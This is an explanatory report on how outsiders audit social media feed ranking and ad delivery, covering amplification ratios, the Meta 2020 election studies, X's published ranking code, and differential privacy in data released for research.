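An outsider can compare the audiences only by age and gender. Burtch and colleagues advise making sure that no difference in either has a t-statistic (a measure similar to Z) above 1.5, because larger values tended to go with imbalance in traits that only Meta can see. Researchers have begun to use this guidance. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of how comments under a post affect readers, optimised its ads for reach to keep the audiences similar. Passing the check makes a large imbalance less likely,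 but the hidden traits may still differ.

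## What aggregate figures show about feed ranking

An ad auditor can buy two ads and send them to the same audience at the same time, but nobody outside the platform can do this with unpaid posts. Feed ranking orders unpaid posts or videos for each user, starting from those available to that user, which depend partly on whom the user follows. An auditor can publish two posts but can't choose who gets the chance to see them, and the public counters don't break viewers down by group.

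The counters also reflect influences other than ranking. Suppose one politician has 100,000 followers and a post with 60,000 views, while another has 20,000 followers and a post with 20,000 views. The first post has more views, but the second has more views per follower (1.0 against 0.6). If 12,000 of the second post's views came from a celebrity's repost, the rest amount to only 0.4 per follower. Each adjustment changes which politician seems to be favoured, but none shows how many people would have seen the posts without ranking. Likes have the same problem, because people can only like what the platform shows them.

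### The amplification ratio

Researchers therefore compare a ranked feed with an unranked one, usually a chronological feed that puts the newest posts from followed accounts first. The amplification ratio is reach under ranking divided by reach in a comparison group with an unranked feed, adjusted for the sizes of the groups:

Amplification ratio = share of the ranked group who saw the posts / share of the unranked group who saw them

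Researchers often subtract 1 and give the result as a percentage, so 0% means equal reach and 100% means double the reach.

Suppose a platform randomly gives four million users a ranked feed and one million an unranked feed. These are two possible results for one party's posts:

| | Ranked group | Unranked group | Total reach | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking helps the party | 400,000 (10%) | 50,000 (5%) | 450,000 | 100% |
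| Ranking makes no difference | 360,000 (9%) | 90,000 (9%) | 450,000 | 0% |

An outsider who knows only that 450,000 people saw the posts can't tell these cases apart. She also needs to know how many of those people were in each group, and only the platform can assign a random sample of all its users to a feed.

Comparing users who chose their own feeds is a poor way to measure the effect of ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that people who used the chronological feed on X, formerly Twitter, were more likely than other users to have a college education (63% against 56%) and to use the site for hard news (73% against 68%). These users might see more political posts under any ranking system.

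### Twitter's unranked group

When Twitter introduced its ranked home feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on a chronological one. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a random 4% who had the ranked feed. The chronological group included nearly two million daily active accounts.

The study covered tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. A user counted as having seen a tweet if at least half of it was on screen for half a second. For each day, the researchers divided the number of people in the ranked group who saw any of a party's tweets by four times the number in the unranked group, because the ranked group was four times as large. They added 1 to each audience count, which avoids dividing by zero, and averaged the daily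 results.

The gaps between the main left-wing and right-wing parties were largest in Canada and the United Kingdom:

| Country | Main left or centre-left party | Main right or centre-right party |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals, 43% | Conservatives, 167% |
| United Kingdom | Labour, 112% | Conservatives, 176% |

On a given day, a Canadian with a ranked feed was 2.67 times as likely to see a tweet from a Conservative legislator as a Canadian with an unranked feed, and 1.43 times as likely to see a tweet from a Liberal legislator. The right-wing party had significantly higher amplification in six of the seven countries; in Germany the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally had lower amplification than moderate ones.

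When Huszár and colleagues calculated a ratio for each politician, however, they found no significant link between amplification and party. The two results can both be true because a party's reach counts each viewer once, however many of its politicians the viewer saw. Take two parties with two politicians each, and ranked and unranked groups of equal size:

| | Unranked reach | Ranked reach | Amplification |
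|---|---|---|---|
| Each politician in either party | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| Party A, if the same 200 ranked users see both politicians | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| Party B, if different ranked users see each politician | 200 | 400 | 100% |

Ranking doubles every politician's reach but increases the reach of only one party. The answer to whether Twitter "favoured the right" in 2020 is therefore different for parties than for politicians.

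The algorithm also influenced the unranked group. Its members could see posts that people with ranked feeds had found and retweeted, and Twitter still recommended accounts for them to follow. Huszár and colleagues expect that contact between the groups made the measured differences smaller than the algorithm's true effect. The ratios don't explain why right-wing parties gained more. The algorithm predicted likes, replies and retweets, so differences in how the parties used Twitter could account for some of the gap.

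### What outsiders could recompute

Most of the researchers worked for Twitter, one was a paid consultant, and the company had to approve publication. The researchers report that the reviewers requested no changes. The study does not meet this report's definition of an external audit, although some data was available to outsiders on request.

Outsiders could get the amplification ratios for political parties, calculated over many random subsets of politicians and days, without the audience counts behind them. This let them redraw the main party comparisons, but not calculate a ratio for, say, women in each party or repeat the comparison between individual politicians.

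The news data went further, with one file giving the daily number of people in each group who saw links to each of the 150 largest outlets. An outsider could calculate the ratio for any of those outlets but could not combine them into new categories, because the file didn't include the number of people who saw links to more than one. If two outlets each reached 1,000 people, their combined audience could be anywhere from 1,000 to 2,000.

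Huszár and colleagues categorised news outlets using two commercial ratings of political bias, and the results depended on the rating. Under one, the most right-wing outlets had marginally higher amplification than the most left-wing ones. Under the other, the most left-wing category had distinctly low amplification (10.5%), and the remaining categories differed little. A sceptic who wanted to try a third rating would have needed Twitter to count the audiences again.

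### The 2020 election studies

Meta gave academics more access for a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Meta's researchers worked with an outside team led by Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker.

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al., 2023) used aggregated data on 208 million US Facebook users to compare the political news they could have seen in their feeds with what they saw and what they engaged with. It found that liberals and conservatives formed largely separate audiences for political news, and that the separation grew at each step. The study's baseline was the posts available for ranking, not a group of users with an unranked feed.

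The increase in audience segregation between the news available to users and the news they saw depended on whether the researchers grouped links by web page or by website. Suppose a video site has two political videos with 1,000 viewers each. Conservatives make up 90% of the first video's audience and 10% of the second's. The audiences are highly segregated when measured by web page, but grouping by website combines them into a single audience that is half conservative.

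Messing (2023), in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, objected that segregation rose after ranking when the researchers counted by website but showed no meaningful overall change when they counted by page. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that segregation did rise in parts of the page-level data, including posts from users and pages and the feeds of people with a strong interest in politics. In Facebook groups, ranking reduced segregation considerably. They added that audience clustering at the two political extremes, which was measured separately, rose under both ways of counting.

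Both sides relied on the same totals, and both made a valid point. The overall page-level result doesn't support the simple claim that ranking increased segregation, but an average can hide opposite effects in groups and pages. Facebook's algorithms also affected which posts were available, since the company recommends friends, pages and groups. David Lazer, who co-led the study, attributed much of the segregation to pages and groups, according to Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*.

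### The chronological-feed experiment

In a second study, by Guess and colleagues, Meta gave randomly chosen participants a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and left a comparison group with the usual ranked one. About 23,000 Facebook users took part. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation, but it did change what people saw. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% smaller in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

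However, the ranked feed differed from the usual one for part of the period. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, designed to make untrustworthy news less visible, which the published experiment did not report (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*). To estimate their effect, Bagchi and colleagues used other Meta totals, which count how often Facebook users viewed widely shared links. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

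The effect of these changes can be roughly estimated. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was 59.1. If the changes had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59.1 / 0.76), and ranking would have reduced untrustworthy content by 22%. But only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after 3 November. Allowing for that, the reduction would have been about 32%. On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm still showed a smaller share of untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference was smaller than the published figure.

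The calculation is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. The experiment counted posts by users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites with poor factual ratings. The 24% drop also comes from a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the news or in what people shared could have affected it. Bagchi and colleagues suspect that a surge in election misinformation masked some of the drop.

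The experiment's records could help settle this. If the untrustworthy share fell after 3 November in the ranked group but not in the chronological group, the emergency changes would be the likely cause. The link totals can't show this difference because they combine all users.

The original authors responded in a letter to *Science*, which had published the experiment. They had already cautioned in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That was a fair warning about other algorithms, but readers could not learn from it that the algorithm under study had changed partway through. Courthouse News reported that Meta told the journal's editor it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

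The argument has since widened to Meta's role in the research. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, deny that the academics gave Meta control over how to code the variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that the emergency changes cast doubt on the data.

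### Comparing two feeds on X

Outsiders can run their own comparison on X because it offers both a ranked feed, "For You", and a chronological one, "Following". *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used test accounts to collect the first 50 tweets from each feed twice a day in November 2022. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) also compared the two feeds within each test account, so differences between users could not affect the result.

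These studies measure what fills a feed, whereas Huszár and colleagues measured how many people saw a set of posts. One can change without the other. If a feed grows from 100 posts to 200 but still has 10 political posts, their share halves although the user sees just as many. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found a similar pattern when it examined three changes to the platform's algorithm. There was a large, lasting effect on the share of political posts in the feed, while their volume changed by less than 1%.

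The two feeds on X also draw on different posts, since "For You" includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A higher share of political posts in "For You" could come from how X selects posts for the feed, how it ranks them, or both.

The word "amplification" also covers several other calculations. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit of X during the 2024 US election, had no unranked group. It compared the ranked feeds of test accounts that followed one political side with those of balanced accounts. If a politician's posts make up 30 of every 1,000 in left-leaning accounts' feeds and 20 of every 1,000 in balanced accounts' feeds, its amplification formula gives about 48%. The formula detects personalisation by political side, but if X boosted that politician equally for everyone, the result would be zero.

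*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) instead subtracted the number of an account's tweets in chronological feeds from the number in ranked feeds. An account that goes from 100 appearances to 150 gains more on this measure than one that goes from 1 to 3, although the second account has the higher ratio. Researchers with the same data can therefore produce different lists of the "most amplified" accounts.

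### An independent experiment

Gauthier and colleagues came closest to recreating Twitter's unranked group without the company's help. In summer 2023 they paid US users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds:

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
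|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |

The largest change was the fall in posts from news organisations. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, but liberal posts were still more common in both feeds.

Among people who had used the chronological feed before the study, switching to the ranked feed moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no significant effect on opinions. One explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then stayed in their chronological feeds. This could also explain why turning off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram had not changed attitudes. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so they may also have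 reacted differently for reasons the researchers didn't measure.

When the ranked feed changes whom people follow, it also changes their chronological feed, which is the baseline for the amplification ratio. Among users who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed ended up with 60% more conservative posts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed, a difference of nine percentage points (roughly 24% versus 15%). If conservative posts made up 30% of the ranked feed, their amplification would be 100% against the 15% baseline but 25% against the 24% baseline. An auditor who compares a long-time user's two feeds may therefore miss much of the algorithm's effect, because the baseline already includes it.

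Independence from X limited the study. Most participants self-reported whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and the sample was too small to compare many kinds of user reliably. X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without telling the researchers.

### What X's published code revealed

Audience counts can show that one kind of post reaches more people, but they rarely explain why. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of X's algorithm analysed its results but not its internal components. X has published parts of its code since March 2023, which in principle lets outsiders look for causes.

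Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the version that X released in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started with the code that assembles the "For You" feed and traced each decision back to its source, setting aside code that the current system never reaches. They then sorted the components into four classes:

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts over 48 hours old are excluded |
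| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the settings in use | Lower scores for accounts the user doesn't follow |
| Interface only | A request to a hidden service and the kind of answer it returns | The ranking model |
| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

The code gathers about 1,700 candidate posts for a user, and a model predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or otherwise engage with each one. The basic score is a weighted sum:

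Score = sum of (weight × predicted probability) over all types of engagement

The release includes neither the model nor the weights that X uses. All 30 weights in the code have a default value of 0.0, which would give every post a score of zero, so X must set the real values elsewhere. They can reverse the order of two posts:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if both weights are 1 | Score if a reply's weight is 27 |
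|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.85 |

In the documentation that accompanied X's 2023 code release, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Without the current weights, an outsider knows which kinds of engagement X predicts but not how much each one affects a post's ranking.

The audit found a change in how X treats the blue checkmark, which users can buy. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of checkmarked authors by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. In the 2025 release, those boosts are gone or remain only in code that no longer runs. The ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status, so a checkmark could raise or lower a post's score, but auditors can't tell from the release by how much. An auditor who only searched the files could have mistaken leftover code for a current boost.

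X has also connected its language model, Grok, to the system. If X turns this feature on, Grok labels each post for spam, violence, low quality and political leaning, among other things. The code lets X filter posts by some of these labels, but it doesn't include Grok's instructions or define the labels. According to a comment in the code, the political label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. Another setting, off by default, logs how many left, right and neutral posts each user receives. If X has turned it on, the company holds much of the data that outsiders have been trying to reconstruct with test accounts and browser extensions.

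The audit found 13 places where running code depends on something missing from the release, including the ranking models, the weights and the switches that determine which components run. The findings therefore describe what the published code can do, and Bekavac and Mayer caution that they can't tell from it what X's live system does.

In January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a separate repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse this system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised monthly updates. The new system relies more heavily on a Grok-like model to rank posts. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X left out the weights "for security reasons". X also published no training data. Researchers also complained that they had no model to run.

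An update in May partly addressed that complaint. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes a complete pipeline that outsiders can run, and Bessi (2026) notes that it comes with a small pre-trained model. Researchers can now test how the parts work together, but the small model's scores may not match those of the model that ranks posts on X.

To test the effect of the checkmark, Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X for the scores of matched posts with the author's status switched on and off. This would be the closest equivalent to running paired ads, since the viewer, the post and the competing posts would stay the same. It would require X to run its own model and share the results.

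## Privacy noise, minimum counts and audits by query

Bekavac and Mayer suggest that X should score matched posts, which would give outsiders results from the company's data without the data itself. Companies often object that even results can expose users, and a total can indeed reveal something about one person. Some protections against this distort an audit badly, while others barely affect it.

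### How totals expose a person

Suppose a platform lets outsiders upload a list of users and tells them exactly how many people on it clicked an ad for debt advice. A list of 1,000 people returns 83. The same list without Ana returns 82, so Ana clicked. If the second answer had also been 83, the person who uploaded the lists would know she hadn't.

The attack also works without an upload tool. If a company reports in March that 12 of its 240 employees use a counselling service, and reports in April, after one person has left, that 11 of 239 use it, colleagues can guess that the person who left was using it.

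Totals for groups that differ by more than one person can also reveal an individual's record. Suppose exactly one of Ana and Ben clicked, exactly one of Ben and Carla clicked, and both Ana and Carla clicked. Each total covers two people, but together they show that Ben didn't click. With enough exact totals for overlapping groups, an attacker can rebuild many of the individual records. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, therefore warn against publishing even the exact number of records in a table. Facebook funded their paper, but the academics on its privacy committee kept editorial control.

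### Rounding, ranges and minimum counts

Rounding to the nearest 10 turns both 83 and 82 into 80, which hides Ana's click. But an attacker who controls two other accounts can add those accounts to the list and click on the ad with both. The true totals are then 85 and 84, which round to 90 and 80 and reveal Ana's click again.

Rounding does little harm to an audit of large groups, because an error of at most five people is small in a count of 1,000. It matters more when the auditor adds up many small counts. If an ad reached four people in each of 200 towns, each town's count would round to zero and the total would omit all 800 viewers.

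Ranges work like coarse rounding and give the auditor less information. If a platform reports that an ad reached 400–499 women and 500–599 men, women could be anywhere from 40% to 50% of the audience. A second ad with the same two ranges could differ from the first by up to ten percentage points. Ranges this wide could hide the seven-point racial gap between the ads for Strayer and Colorado State.

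With a minimum count, the platform withholds any figure below a threshold, such as 10. This fails if the withheld figure can be calculated from others. If an ad reached 312 people, 305 of them men, subtraction gives seven for everyone else. To prevent this, the platform has to withhold a second figure, so the auditor loses data on more than the small group. The remaining data may also be unrepresentative, because small counts often belong to different kinds of people or posts than large ones.

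The fourth defence is to add a random number to each count. The answers of 83 and 82 might become 89 and 79, and the difference then reveals almost nothing about Ana. Random noise has advantages for an auditor because it averages zero, so it doesn't push results in a particular direction, and because its typical size can be made public.

If a platform protects privacy by adding new random noise to each answer, an attacker can ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the noise to a tenth. To prevent this, the platform has to limit the number of questions or add more noise to each answer.

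### Differential privacy and epsilon

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about one person. Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes Ana's records. A method M that adds noise is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

P(M(with Ana) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(without Ana) is in S)

The same must hold when the two datasets are swapped. Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so including Ana's records can make any result at most 11% more likely. Some versions also allow a small probability that the limit fails.

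Adding or removing one person changes the true value of a simple count by at most one. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, therefore satisfies ε-differential privacy if the distribution's scale is 1/ε. The noise then has a standard deviation of √2/ε.

Kifer and colleagues explain epsilon through an attacker who tries to tell whether Ana is in the data. Suppose the attacker's test wrongly says yes 5% of the time when she is absent. When she is present, it can say yes at most e^ε times as often:

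| Epsilon | Highest chance of detecting Ana | Standard deviation of noise on a count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.5 |

At 3, this guarantee is almost worthless, although the noise may still make an actual attack difficult.

The epsilons of separate answers add up, so ten answers at 0.1 each have a combined epsilon of at most 1. A platform can therefore set a total "privacy budget" and stop answering when it runs out. More sophisticated accounting often gives a lower combined epsilon, but the budget is still finite. Several groups of researchers sharing one budget may exhaust it quickly. If each group gets its own, the platform needs contracts to stop them from pooling their answers.

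Differential privacy also doesn't prevent every inference that people might call a privacy violation. A study can find that certain Facebook likes are associated with a particular sexual orientation without revealing anything about any one participant. Someone can then use the finding to guess Ana's orientation from her public likes, even if she wasn't in the study.

### What the noise costs an auditor

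Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of a group saw an ad. She knows the size of the group, and the platform adds Laplace noise to the number of viewers with an epsilon of 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of 14 people whatever the group's size. Her estimate would also vary by chance without the noise, because the group is only a sample. If the true share is 50%, the typical errors in percentage points are:

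| People in group | Error from sampling | Error from noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 28.3 | 29.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For a group of 50, the noise makes the estimate useless. For a group of 1,000, noise of 1.4 points is minor for most purposes, though nearly as large as the sampling error. To match the precision of 1,000 people without noise, an auditor would need about 1,525 people, or about 1,008 at an epsilon of 1.

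*Differentially Private Survey Research* likewise describes the drawback of privacy noise as larger standard errors, which researchers can overcome with somewhat larger samples. This works for an auditor who can recruit more people or buy more ads, but someone studying a town with 50 users has no larger sample to collect.

Detailed breakdowns also make totals noisier. If an auditor adds up 50 separate noisy counts, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 14.1 × √50, or about 100 people. Asking the platform for the total directly would keep it at 14.1, so an auditor should decide which totals she needs before using the privacy budget.

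### The Facebook URLs dataset

The best-known use of differential privacy on social media data is a dataset that Facebook released in 2020 through Social Science One, an academic body that chose which researchers got access. King and Persily, who led the project, report in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that the dataset contains more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links that Facebook users had shared between January 2017 and July 2019. They had expected to produce it in about two months, but it took twenty, mostly because of negotiations over privacy and the systems that Facebook had to build.

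For each link, the dataset gives the number of people who viewed, clicked on, shared or commented on it, and the number who chose each reaction, such as "angry". Facebook's *Private environment data tables* also lists a count of people who shared a link without clicking on it. The figures are broken down by month, country, age range and gender, and for US users also by political leaning, estimated from the pages they followed. The dataset gives much more detail than the public counters on a post, but it has no rows for individual people.

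Facebook originally wanted to let approved researchers run their own queries on the underlying records. According to Kifer and colleagues, no existing system could do this. The available software was designed for data with one row per user, but Facebook had a row for each action. The records of what people saw also grew by more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a day. Facebook released a table as a stopgap.

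The dataset had two privacy protections. First, it included a link only if its number of public shares, plus Laplace noise with a scale of 5, exceeded 100. A link with 95 shares therefore had about an 18% chance of inclusion. Second, the counts of user actions contained normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 10 for most types of action and a much larger one for views.

The formal guarantee applied to each action separately, so it hid whether a user had clicked on a particular link but gave weaker protection to their whole history. Kifer and colleagues give the example of an epsilon of 0.001 per action. Someone with 1,000 actions gets protection similar to an epsilon of 1 for the whole person, and someone with 3,000 actions gets the equivalent of about 3. Facebook chose its setting so that 99% of users in the data had strong protection for all their actions. The most active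 1% had less, although some of them may have had the most to hide. Kifer and colleagues call this a principled compromise and recommend that companies work towards protecting whole people.

Noise of this size overwhelms small counts. If six women aged 25 to 34 reacted angrily to a link in one month, the published figure could easily be 16 or −4. But if a researcher adds up 10,000 figures that each have a true count of six, the true total is 60,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of only 1,000, or 1.7% of the total.

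Facebook left the negative counts in the data for this reason. If it had replaced them with zeros, groups with no angry reactions would have had an average published count of about four. Across 10,000 such groups, that would have added about 40,000 angry reactions that never happened.

### The bias from the minimum count

The 100-share minimum distorted one basic statistic more than the noise did, although most of the discussion of the dataset concerned the noise. In *Research note*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021) estimated what share of US users' clicks went to fake news. They compared Facebook's figures for December 2018 with a random sample of 1,000 links that members of a Nielsen web panel had clicked on in their Facebook feeds. The panel data had no minimum and no noise. They counted as fake news anything from 624 websites that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified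 as false, deceptive, low-quality or extremely partisan.

| | All panel links | Share of these links found in Facebook's dataset | Panel links found in the dataset | Facebook's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| Other news | 24% | 50% | 39% | 38% |
| Not news | 74% | 23% | 55% | 52% |

A researcher with only Facebook's dataset would have concluded that one click in ten went to fake news, while the panel suggested one in forty. The second column accounts for most of the difference. Multiplying the first column by the second gives 2.1, 12 and 17, and the 2.1 for fake news is about 7% of the total. People often share fake news publicly, so most of it passed the minimum. They may click on an ad for shoes without sharing it, so most links like that were missing from the dataset.

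The exact size of the bias is uncertain. The panel sample contained only about 25 fake news links, so sampling error alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 6.5. The panel also covered only desktop computers, and Facebook had mistakenly left some US users out of its dataset. But the comparison within the panel, which doesn't use Facebook's click counts, still shows the share of fake news rising from 2.5% to 7%. *Appendix 1* (2021) to the study reports that Facebook's internal check also largely replicated the result.

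A lower minimum might not have helped much. When Allen and colleagues applied different minimums to the panel data, using a narrower count of public shares, most of the change came from removing links with no shares. In Facebook's own check, the biggest jump came nearer 25 shares.

They would prefer to drop the minimum count and rely on noise. But the minimum was meant to keep out links whose addresses are themselves private, such as a link to a family photo album, and adding noise to the counts doesn't hide an address. For these links, they suggest publishing only the website's name, so that a researcher could count clicks on a photo-sharing site without seeing whose album people had opened.

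The 100-share minimum also undermines comparisons between countries. A fake story can reach 100 shares more easily in India than in a small country, so the dataset would make India's problem look worse even if users in both countries saw fake news equally often.

### Correcting for noise of a known size

Adding up noisy counts gives an unbiased total, but many other calculations give biased results. Suppose a researcher asks whether links with more angry reactions also get more shares. The noise makes some links appear to have many more angry reactions than they do, and others fewer. These false differences are unrelated to shares, so the relationship looks weaker than it is.

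Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, adapted methods for dealing with ordinary measurement error to this problem. They warn that ignoring the noise can also exaggerate a relationship or reverse its direction. In the simplest case, with one noisy explanatory variable, the standard correction is:

Corrected slope = measured slope × observed variance / (observed variance − noise variance)

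If the published counts of angry reactions have a variance of 400, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and therefore a variance of 100, the true counts have a variance of about 300. Correcting for the noise changes a measured slope of 0.6 extra shares per angry reaction to 0.6 × 400 / 300, or 0.8. As with labelling errors, the correction removes the bias but increases the standard error.

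Evans and King extend this to regressions with several variables and to descriptive statistics, and provide free software. Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* tells researchers that ignoring the noise is usually a mistake.

The correction works only if the researcher knows how much noise the company added. The corrected slope would have been 0.64 if the standard deviation had been 5 instead of 10, and about 1.4 if it had been 15. Someone who saw only the published counts couldn't tell which slope was right.

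Secret noise also makes significance tests unreliable. Suppose 50% of 1,000 men and 45% of 1,000 women appear to have seen an ad. If the platform added Laplace noise to both counts, the gap is significant at the 5% level with an epsilon of 1 (Z is about 2.2) but not with an epsilon of 0.1 (Z is about 1.7).

There is no good privacy reason to keep the size of the noise secret. Kifer and colleagues note that a correctly built system stays secure even when its code is public, because the protection comes from the random draws. A company has to keep those draws secret, but it can publish their standard deviation. Meta has not disclosed the size of the noise in its compliance reports under the 2022 settlement, so readers can't correct for it.

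### Auditing the predictions directly

A better-designed dataset would still describe only what happened on the platform, which depends on much more than the algorithm. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, propose letting approved auditors query the part of the system that predicts how interested each user will be in an ad or post. They call this platform-supported auditing. For a job ad, it would work like this:

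1. The auditor recruits people whose gender and qualifications she knows, or asks the platform for a random sample of users who have disclosed these traits. She uploads the ad and a separate list for each group.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for every person on the lists, but doesn't have to show them the ad. It holds inputs such as the time of day constant for everyone.
3. The platform counts how many people in each group received each score, adds noise and returns only the noisy counts.
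4. The auditor compares the groups using a definition of fairness that suits the question. For jobs, Imana and colleagues compare only qualified people.

The noise is necessary because a score can reveal private information about a user. If the platform predicts that a user will be very interested in disability insurance, that user may be disabled or caring for someone who is.

Take an invented example with 2,000 qualified women, 2,000 qualified men and an epsilon of 0.1:

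| Score | Women, true count | Women, returned count | Men, true count | Men, returned count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 912 | 600 | 591 |
| Medium | 700 | 683 | 800 | 806 |
| High | 400 | 409 | 600 | 622 |

The auditor would calculate that 20.5% of the women and 31.1% of the men received a high score. The true figures are 20% and 30%, so the noise barely changes the result. Each person appears in only one row, so the epsilon for the whole table is 0.1 rather than the sum of 0.1 for each row.

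No delivery report contains this information. A query could have shown whether Facebook predicted that women would be less interested than men in Lambrecht and Tucker's science careers ad. The auditor could also study race without separating voters by region, because she would already know each person's race. And she could submit unpaid posts, which have no advertiser's report.

Equal scores wouldn't guarantee equal delivery, because other advertisers might still bid more to reach women. If the scores differed, the auditor wouldn't know why the model made those predictions, since the auditor doesn't see the model or its training data. Paired ads would still be useful for checking who sees the ad.

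### How many people a query needs

Imana and colleagues prove that privacy noise increases the required sample by a factor of at most 6.34, and typically about four. Their main example has two groups and 100 possible scores. The auditor accepts a gap of up to 20 percentage points between the groups and wants 95% confidence. She needs 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with it. The proof assumes that epsilon is more than half the accepted gap, or more than 0.1 in this example.

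The factor of four arises because the proof reserves half of the allowed error for sampling and half for noise, and halving the sampling allowance quadruples the required sample. This split is reasonable at an epsilon just above 0.1, but weaker privacy settings require far fewer people than the paper's headline figure implies. At an epsilon of 1, noise takes up much less of the allowance, and the same inequalities give about 650 people per group.

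The accepted gap affects the required sample size more than the noise does. A gap of twenty points is nearly three times the largest skew in the 2024 college audit's tests with neutral pictures, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. If the auditor accepts only five points, the formula requires about 7,200 people per group without noise and 30,000 with it. All of them have to be qualified for the job, and it would be difficult to find that many qualified volunteers.

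The fairness measure in the example can also miss an extreme disparity because it compares the groups one score at a time. Suppose men's scores are spread evenly from 51 to 100 and women's from 1 to 50. Every man scores higher than every woman, but at any particular score there are only 2% of one group and none of the other. The largest gap is therefore two percentage points, and the algorithm passes a 20-point test.

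For continuous scores, Imana and colleagues mention the alternative of comparing the share of each group above a given score. In this example, 100% of men and no women score above 50, so the disparity would be obvious. When there are many possible scores, an auditor should use this version or ask the platform to group the scores into a few wide ranges.

Each question uses part of the privacy budget. If the total epsilon is 1 and the auditor tests ten job ads on the same people, dividing it evenly gives each test an epsilon of 0.1. She could recruit new people for later tests, but that costs money. Imana and colleagues leave open how to divide the budget and how often to renew it.

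### What the auditor takes on trust

The auditor can't see whether the platform ran the same model that it uses for real ads, scored everyone on the list or added only the agreed noise. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the platform to do all three is a strong assumption. They argue that a company that cheated would risk its reputation and legal penalties, such as those Volkswagen faced for breaking emissions rules. They also argue that the involvement of a second party discourages abuse, as it does in financial auditing.

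Volkswagen's cars could recognise an official test and reduce their emissions while it lasted, and the company was caught because outsiders measured cars on the road. Similarly, a platform would know that a query came from an auditor and could answer it with a different model from the one it uses for real ads. Buying ordinary ads at unpredictable times would help to expose this. If the queries showed equal scores for men and women but real ads repeatedly reached far more men, the auditor would have reason to ask for an explanation.

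The platform also needs assurance, because an approved researcher could use queries to learn about its business or could mishandle the volunteers' details. The proposal limits the first risk by withholding the code, the training data and individual scores. Noise can't prevent the mishandling of volunteers' details, because the researcher collects them herself.

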